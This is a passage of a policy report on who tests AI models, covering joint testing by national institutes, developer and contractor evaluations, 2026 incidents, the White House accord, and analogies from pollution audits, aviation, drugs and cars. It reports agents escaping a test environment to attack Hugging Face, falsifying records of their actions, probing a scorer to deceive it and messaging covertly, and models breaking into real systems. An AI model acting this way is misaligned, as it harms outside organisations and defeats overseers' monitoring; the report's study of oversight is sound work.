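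Annotators had also disagreed in the February exercise, which Vij and colleagues describe. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the models had given different answers, so differences between annotators could explain at most a fifth. For example, French and English answers to the same prompt about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to be harmful. Local law also mattered, as one prompt asked for help in copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

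France tried to improve the automated marking in July. The judge model originally had to work out whether a task was malicious before marking it, although the testers already knew the answer. France removed that step and had the judge check whether the agent's tools had failed. This makes it easier to distinguish an agent that chose not to do harm from one that tried and could not.

In the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each. They first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched. Each then varied different settings, so the exercise compares settings more than it compares testers. It produced several practical lessons:

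- The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did.
- Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts added little.
- Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, solved almost no more tasks.
- Signs of a fault in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

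The last problem can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The lesson about token limits may not apply to newer models, since Epoch AI found more solutions in its 2026 tests when it spent more.

Dividing the analysis among six institutes saved work but may have made mistakes harder to catch. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, and that Model F was unaffected. Their summary of key findings reverses the two models.

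### Sharing the work and sharing control

Joint testing reduces costs. Singapore wrote the annotation guides and set up the software once, and each member then needed speakers of only one to three languages. A country working alone would have had to hire speakers of all eight or give up the comparison. Shared tasks and settings also make the results easier to compare than those of separate national tests.

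But not every member that shared the work had control over it. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in Kenya's position can contribute to evaluations without being able to decide what counts as harm or repeat a test for itself. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

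Their records can't show whether Kenya wanted to run models. Canada, a much richer country, didn't run any either, and may have preferred to contribute its language skills. The dependence on Singapore is also weaker than the division of work suggests, because Moonshot is open source and the February test items are public. Kenya could repeat those tests on an open-weight model if it had the staff and computing power. The drawback of publishing the items is that developers can train on them.

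For the July exercise, the answers to the five questions are mixed. Singapore and the UK largely chose the tests and ran them with a few other members, and the governments presumably paid their own staff. Nobody controlled access to the open-weight models. The members published the results jointly but did not name the models, so a buyer could not use the scores to choose between products. Leaving out the names was reasonable for an exercise about method, but it means the network has not yet shown that its members would jointly publish a bad result about a named company.

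As far as the published reports show, the network has not jointly tested an unreleased model either. Developers give UK AISI unreleased models under voluntary agreements with Britain, and the institute would probably need a developer's consent to pass a model to nine other members. Every extra recipient adds a risk of leaks. Members could share conclusions more easily than models. Canada's institute favours "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker or spoil a test.

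Agreements between two countries may go further. Britain and Canada plan to share information on the risks of frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If the developer allowed it, a Canadian specialist on loan to UK AISI could work on a model that Canada's institute cannot access.

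Smaller countries would still depend on Britain's access, which depends on the US government. While Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the US in September 2026, no other member abroad could have tested it in place of UK AISI.

The American role in joint testing had already shrunk. The US helped lead the 2024 pilot, but Adan and colleagues record only American comments on the hacking analysis in February 2025 and no part in the July exercise. The other members managed without American participation, although they used a version of one hacking benchmark that CAISI had written and published. Joint work on methods can evidently survive an American withdrawal because published code and open-weight models remain available, but these can't replace early access to closed American models.

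In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Together, these countries are a larger market than any of them alone, so American developers would have more reason to give them early access. But in September the White House asked the companies to withhold their models, so a joint approach would have to persuade the American government as well as the companies.

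## Testing by developers and by the auditors they hire

Most national institutes cannot test a closed frontier model before its release, so their governments must rely on what the developer reports. The developer runs its own tests, sometimes invites outsiders to run more, and summarises both in its system card. In 2026 several of these tests went badly wrong, and the investigations that followed revealed far more about how developers and their contractors work than system cards usually do.

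### Developers' own tests

A developer can test a model repeatedly during training, and can also test internal models it never sells. It has plenty of computing power for this. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a single cyber benchmark, ExploitGym, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). UK AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges that month had 122 runs.

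Running a faulty test more times does not fix it. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the flaw that the task specifies. This was unintentional, as it is often hard to know in advance whether an attacker can use a flaw. A low score could therefore result from impossible tasks.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that a developer can end up as both the creator and the main assessor of its technology. The developer also chooses which results to emphasise. OpenAI, for example, left UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra out of its launch announcement.

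Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings in their system cards. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version. Anthropic released a later version. The card gave governments a warning they would otherwise have missed, but Anthropic decided whether to publish the advice and whether to follow it.

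### Who pays private evaluators, and how they can lose access

METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Barnes, earlier wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. UK AISI is now one of METR's funders, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical help on loss-of-control risks.

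METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their August investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. CAISI would have to spend 4% of its annual appropriation to buy that much at the same prices. METR also competes with the companies for staff, and Barnes says fundraising limits its hiring because AI companies' pay has risen so much.

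Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, tests how well models can hack. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that the company has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms. Irregular also recommends safeguards to the developers whose models it tests. Developers presumably pay for this work, and only a few companies train frontier models, so losing one client could hurt its business.

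A developer can stop working with an evaluator without any public dispute. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement, said that METR wanted formal arrangements and access commitments from developers but had neither. METR has since done formal evaluations under non-disclosure agreements, but a developer can still choose not to invite it to test the next model.

If a developer stopped cooperating with METR, the public might not notice, because outsiders would see only that METR had published no report. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes a policy under which only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are evaluating, and they refer to the model by codename. This secrecy probably makes developers more willing to share unreleased models.

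| Question | Developer's own test | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | The developer | METR | Irregular, presumably with its client |
| Who runs it? | The developer | METR | Irregular |
| Who pays? | The developer | METR's donors, with free model use from OpenAI | Presumably the developer |
| Who controls access? | The developer | OpenAI | The developer |
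| Who decides what is published? | The developer | METR, subject to OpenAI's approval | Mostly the developer |

### How OpenAI found out about its own breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the order in which the two companies discovered what had happened:

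| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The attack is at its height |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The victim therefore disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In May, its agents had begun sending each other messages through an internal software store, and in early July they caused it to go down. The company acknowledges that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

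OpenAI describes the test as routine and the agents' actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the tasks. It had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could really do. It says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

Evaluators commonly disable such safeguards, and UK AISI had done so before its own incident that month. But this practice doesn't explain the weak monitoring, because a monitor that stops an agent only when it leaves the permitted area does not lower the agent's score on legitimate tasks. OpenAI has since promised to monitor its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely.

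No government body appears to have discovered the breach before the companies did. NIST has not described any role for CAISI in supervising OpenAI's own tests, and the European Commission learned of some of that summer's incidents from the press. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that he could not be sure the case was unprecedented, because companies in the US report such incidents voluntarily.

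### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. They took no payment apart from the free credits.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had requested. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problems. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not check its claims.

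OpenAI gave the researchers more access as the work went on. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a second set of nearly 1,200, which overlapped with the first. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, told The Indian Express that they learned about the agents' complex organisation only on the last day, so a report based on the original two days would have missed it.

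The researchers also checked whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had given them a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is stronger evidence than a company's assurance, although both sets of data came from OpenAI.

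Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they analysed it with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule out that it had. Cross-checking with another company's model would have helped, and NIST and its partners recommended this practice in October. But OpenAI might have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts.

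OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the researchers' private report to OpenAI, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Other evaluators could include a similar statement, which lets readers know if something important is missing without revealing confidential information.

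OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they say that METR relies on good relations with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but the researchers stand by their conclusions.

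The published report was unflattering. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that some had developed ways to falsify records of their own actions. It also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could deceive it. They were commonly believed to be stealing the test answers, but they could already generate those. OpenAI's own report did not include the exact prompt that OpenAI had given the agents, and Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's.

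The main criticism is that the researchers could not examine enough. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than the part his colleague had investigated. That attack continued after 13 July, so it was outside the agreed dates. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, said intellectual property did not justify restricting access, since outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that the investigation set an important precedent and that the company would use the experience to better support future investigations.

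### One contractor, four developers

In a separate problem that summer, models in some of Irregular's tests had internet access that they were not supposed to have. They broke into real systems, usually treating them as part of the exercise. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July, and attributes the breaches at all four to one issue.

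Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed theirs by 7 August. Google was last, about seven weeks after the first disclosure. Companies may need time to investigate and warn victims, but no common deadline applied to these four. As with the Hugging Face breach, no government body appears to have found these incidents first.

Anthropic gave the most detail. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past cyber evaluation runs (The Blaze, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, 2026). It found three incidents across six runs, which compromised three organisations. Irregular's warning came at about the same time, and either the warning or the review may have prompted the other. Anadolu Agency dated the misconfigured tests to April, so the problem may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

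Such incidents are hard for an outside auditor to find by sampling. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for a 50% chance. Searching network records for connections to outside systems would be much quicker, but the developer or its contractor would have to hand over complete records.

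Anthropic blamed the failure on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left computers running Claude connected to the internet while the models were told they had no access. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a misconfiguration that the models made worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Both explanations are plausible, and they show that responsibility for containment was unclear, because each company could have checked the connection and neither did so in time.

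Irregular has been less open about the total number of incidents. It declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Its own account, published on 14 August, did not state how many of its tests had ended in an attack on a real system. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the account as heavy on "marketing spin". Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, but only it could have known the full number.

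Sharing one contractor has some advantages for developers and the public. The contractor can run the same tests on several companies' models and, when it finds a fault, fix it for every client at once. Irregular seems to have recognised that the four companies had the same problem, which each might have missed alone.

But one mistake can also affect much of the industry. The outside cyber tests in four companies' safety reports could all have come from one firm with 45 employees, yet a government reading those reports might assume that four independent teams had checked the models. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, thinks that companies like Irregular are necessary but that testers need better safeguards. Governments could at least ask developers to name their evaluators, so that officials can tell when several results depend on the same one.

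### The White House accord

The Trump administration's response to these incidents relies on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, one of the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no such agreement.

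*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed.

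Officials and the companies agreed on dates when they met on 3 December, according to CNA:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

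The companies therefore have to hire an auditor up to a month before they need to have the standards it will presumably check. The auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own advice.

The auditor's task is also narrower than testing a model. The auditor has to establish whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company intended to monitor a tenth of its agents' runs and did so, an auditor could give it a clean report without asking whether a tenth was enough. A good auditor would ask, but the accord does not require it. OpenAI's breach shows why this matters, since the company needed to know whether its monitoring could catch agents that were looking for ways around the controls.

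The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test, names no auditors, and imposes no penalties. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there is no government certification. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish audit reports. An auditor who found a serious danger would report it to the company's board committee, and neither CAISI nor the public would necessarily hear of it.

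Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts this with his June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. The accord and the order can coexist, since auditors could check a company's controls while CAISI tests its models. But CAISI could learn much more from its tests if it also saw the auditors' findings.

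The accord still has some strengths. Its approach is familiar, since large companies in finance, health care and manufacturing already combine internal controls with outside audits and board oversight. Rival developers have publicly agreed to it, and it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. The deadlines also make it easier for outsiders to notice failures in steps that the companies have to announce, though not in audits that remain confidential.

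### Embedded evaluators and state laws

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further than the accord by admitting embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. Both pledges are voluntary, so neither gives an evaluator a right to stay if the company changes its mind.

METR has already tried something similar at Anthropic. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR disclosed in March 2026. An outsider with access only to the finished model could not have done this. The work tested safeguards, which the agreement for the August investigation at OpenAI excluded.

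A permanent evaluator could notice problems before they became public. At OpenAI, someone with access to internal records in May might have asked why agents in separate environments were leaving each other messages. Researchers who arrived at the end of July could only reconstruct what had happened. But an evaluator who spends months with the same colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them. The value of the pledges will depend on who selects the evaluators, who can remove them, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes.

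States have considered more formal arrangements. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so a developer could not skip the audit in a bad year. The developer could still benefit from choosing a lenient auditor unless the rules prevent this.

The 2025 versions of two California bills deal more directly with who checks AI systems. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, with some legal protection for developers whose systems they certified. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. A register helps officials find auditors and record complaints about them, but it doesn't prove that the auditors can test a frontier model.

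### Whether developers should choose their testers

Developers can arrange outside testing quickly. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI eight days after the company announced the breach. The European Commission, by comparison, sent its first formal questions at least three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI also let the researchers interview nine of its staff, turned off cyber filters that had interfered with their analysis, and let them process text up to ten times as fast. A government would find it hard to order such help in advance, because nobody knew at the start what the investigation would need.

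Developers can also pay for specialists whom governments struggle to recruit. They have strong reasons to hire competent testers and want accurate results, because an undetected flaw can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or government restrictions.

But a company can want accurate results for itself and still prefer that the public see a milder version. If it selects the tester, sets the scope and can choose not to invite the tester back, the tester has a reason to avoid offending it unnecessarily. METR's footnote shows that even researchers who accept no fees feel this pressure. A commercial firm that depends on developers for its income may feel it more strongly, although Irregular's case shows poor containment and limited disclosure, not lenient scoring.

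There is little evidence that METR has softened its main findings. It published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents and disclosed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. The agreed scope of an investigation is a more serious problem, because a report can be entirely accurate and still omit the most dangerous events. A government that relies on such a report should find out what the developer excluded and be able to investigate it separately. In the US, CAISI would need the developer's consent to do that.

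## Evidence from other industries on who pays the tester

Outside testing of AI models is only a few years old, so there is little direct evidence on how a developer's choice of tester affects the results. Other industries have used outside testers for much longer. The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution.

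### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. Among other safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

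These safeguards did not keep the audits honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore probably reported measurements they had not taken. Plants could shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors known for leniency got more business.

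The researchers and the Board tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered proper measurements and a small profit.
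- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated some readings at these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both systems.

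Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass and close enough to the limit to look believable.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

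Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants combined. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also made the difference larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

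The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The Board used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly on plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

### What the experiment can and cannot credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so their experiment does not show how much each part contributed, or whether random assignment or paying auditors from a central pool would have worked alone.

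Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules, not from a better group of auditors. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the timing.

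Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant, and still invent the readings. Checks are weaker if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. This is economic reasoning, not a measured result, but it is a good reason to be sceptical of any reform that adopts only one part.

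Gujarat's Board approved a similar system in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so plants no longer choose them, but J-PAL says the plants still pay a fixed cost for each audit. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and give a government official's report precedence over an auditor's if the two conflict.

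### How far pollution audits resemble AI testing

AI developers choose their outside evaluators, just as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. They will also choose the auditors they promised to hire under the White House accord. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as those auditors did, but hardly anyone repeats their tests, so invented results would leave little evidence.

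The repeat visits worked because two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar results. AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure a model, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Paying AI evaluators for agreement with a second tester could do harm, because an evaluator who found a dangerous ability that the second tester missed would look inaccurate and earn less. A government could avoid this by having the second tester replay the first tester's transcripts with exactly the same settings.

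Random checks also work better in a large industry. If a government rechecks a random 20% of results, as in Gujarat, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one checked. An AI auditor who wrote three lenient reports in a year would have only about a 49% chance. With so few frontier models, a government would do better to check part of every evaluation than to check one model in five in full.

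Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, so assigning testers at random might often pick the same one or an unqualified one. An audit under the new rules cost about $900, while METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing in their six days at OpenAI.

The fall in pollution depended on penalties as well as honest reports. Before the experiment, the Board had done little with the audits. Manufacturers complained in court that this made the audits useless, and in 2010 the judges ordered the Board to act on the reports (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016). CAISI cannot block a model after a bad result, so better incentives for AI evaluators might make their reports more accurate without making the models safer.

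### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Congress requires the FAA to run a programme that delegates part of this work to manufacturers. Boeing engineers in the programme check some of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the plane less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

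*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, which the staff concluded kept important information from pilots and helped the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America.

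JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main factors, meaning that the employees who represented the FAA also had duties to Boeing. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts. Expertise inside an agency is of little use if its managers side with the company.

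A second inquiry, by an international panel of aviation authorities called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also recommended reviewing whether the FAA's Boeing office had enough experienced engineers. When an agency hands over most of the detailed work, its own engineers get less practice, so they may be unable to tell when a company has left something out.

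Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons" and had cooperated fully with the investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but agreed that it could improve. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The investigators replied that if a plane model can comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules are faulty. Auditors under the White House accord could likewise approve controls that comply with a company's rules and still fail.

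### The case for delegation and the 2020 reform

Delegation has advantages. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better than any inspector can, and the FAA would need far more specialists to do all the work itself. Delegation also does not always lead to dangerous planes. Even the House investigators acknowledge "significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades", when the FAA delegated heavily.

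But delegation probably deserves only a small part of the credit for this record. Pilot training and air traffic control also made flying safer, and crash investigators publish their findings so every airline can learn from an accident. The record shows that an aviation system can be very safe with delegation, but not how safe the same system would have been without it.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each company employee who works on its behalf, and the company may not interfere with them. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical system, it must check the company's assumptions about how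 pilots will react. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

Like Boeing, AI developers know more about their products than the government does. They also have more freedom in the US, where no agency approves the employees who test their models or has a general power to make developers disclose what they find. An AI version of the 2020 law would first have to create a duty to disclose.

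The 737 MAX also shows a danger in exempting products that resemble older ones. The FAA certified it by amending the approval of a plane it first certified in 1967. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption for AI models, and in both cases the company is usually the first to judge whether a change matters.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on what happens after a failure. An airliner crash is obvious, and authorities could ground every 737 MAX within days. An AI model may help a criminal without anyone noticing, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. These differences make it riskier to delegate AI testing than aircraft certification, even though governments have a greater shortage of AI specialists than of aviation specialists.

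### Fees from drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies to review their drugs. Congress authorised these fees in 1992. For fiscal 2026, the fee is $4,682,003 for an application that includes clinical data and $442,213 a year for a drug on the market, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, reports that fees of all kinds provide about half of the agency's budget. The share must be higher for drug reviews, because taxes pay for most of the FDA's work on food.

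BIO (2026), which represents biotechnology companies, credits the fees with largely eliminating the "drug lag", the delay in approving medicines already available abroad. BIO has an interest in quick approvals, but its explanation is plausible. The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to aim for review deadlines, now ten months for most standard applications. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the extra staff and how much from the deadlines.

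A drug company cannot choose its reviewer, and it pays the application fee whatever the FDA decides. One applicant therefore has much less influence over the FDA than a Gujarat plant had over its auditor. The industry as a whole has more influence than a single applicant, because it negotiates the terms with the agency every five years. In April 2026 seven FDA officials met six industry representatives, including some from Eli Lilly, Bayer and Vertex, to discuss the financial details of the next agreement, according to the FDA's minutes (2026).

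The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on 30 September 2027. Everyone involved therefore treats the renewal law as one that Congress "must pass" (Law360, 2026) and uses it to seek other changes in how the agency reviews products. Because the FDA could lose a large part of its budget without renewal, it is in a poor position to refuse the industry's requests.

There is some evidence that the deadlines affect decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The finding is about haste and does not show that reviewers favour companies because of the fees. But the agency accepted the deadlines in return for the fees, so the industry may have influenced the reviews without pressuring any reviewer.

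Congress tried to prevent fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect the fees only if its ordinary appropriation stays at or above its adjusted 1997 level. It must also spend a minimum amount of that appropriation on drug reviews. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that FDA employees feared a House budget for 2026 would force the agency to cut work that the fees do not fund in order to meet its minimum spending on reviews.

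The FDA also relies on industry tests, as AI regulators do. Drug companies usually run and pay for the trials, and FDA staff review the data. This works better than reading a developer's system card because the FDA can demand the detailed results, question the method before a trial starts and refuse approval if the evidence is poor. A government that had these powers over AI developers would not have to repeat every test, but it would still need people who could recognise a bad test.

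Fewer companies would pay fees for AI testing than for drug review. The drug industry includes hundreds of companies, so the FDA can offend one without risking much of its income. CAISI has testing agreements with only five developers, and under proposals to charge AI developers fees, each could become a major source of its income. Drug trials also follow methods that doctors and statisticians have developed over decades, and AI evaluators have not had time to develop comparable ones. But fees could ease CAISI's shortage of money, since a single drug application brings the FDA nearly half as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year.

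### Cars that the government buys and crashes

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards and has tested cars for compliance since 1968, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents carmakers, calls the term "self-certification" misleading because the government runs these tests. The council has an interest in defending the system, but it is right that government tests make a carmaker's certification more credible.

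NHTSA also crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the results, as the Associated Press described when comparing car safety with AI testing. The government usually chooses and buys these cars from dealers' lots. It cannot afford to test every model, so it concentrates on ones that are new, heavily redesigned or likely to sell well.

The government buys the cars it tests from dealers, so it gets the same cars as the public. A manufacturer cannot send a specially strengthened car, whereas a face recognition company can send NIST software that it does not sell. The manufacturer also cannot decline the test, end the tester's contract or keep a poor score secret.

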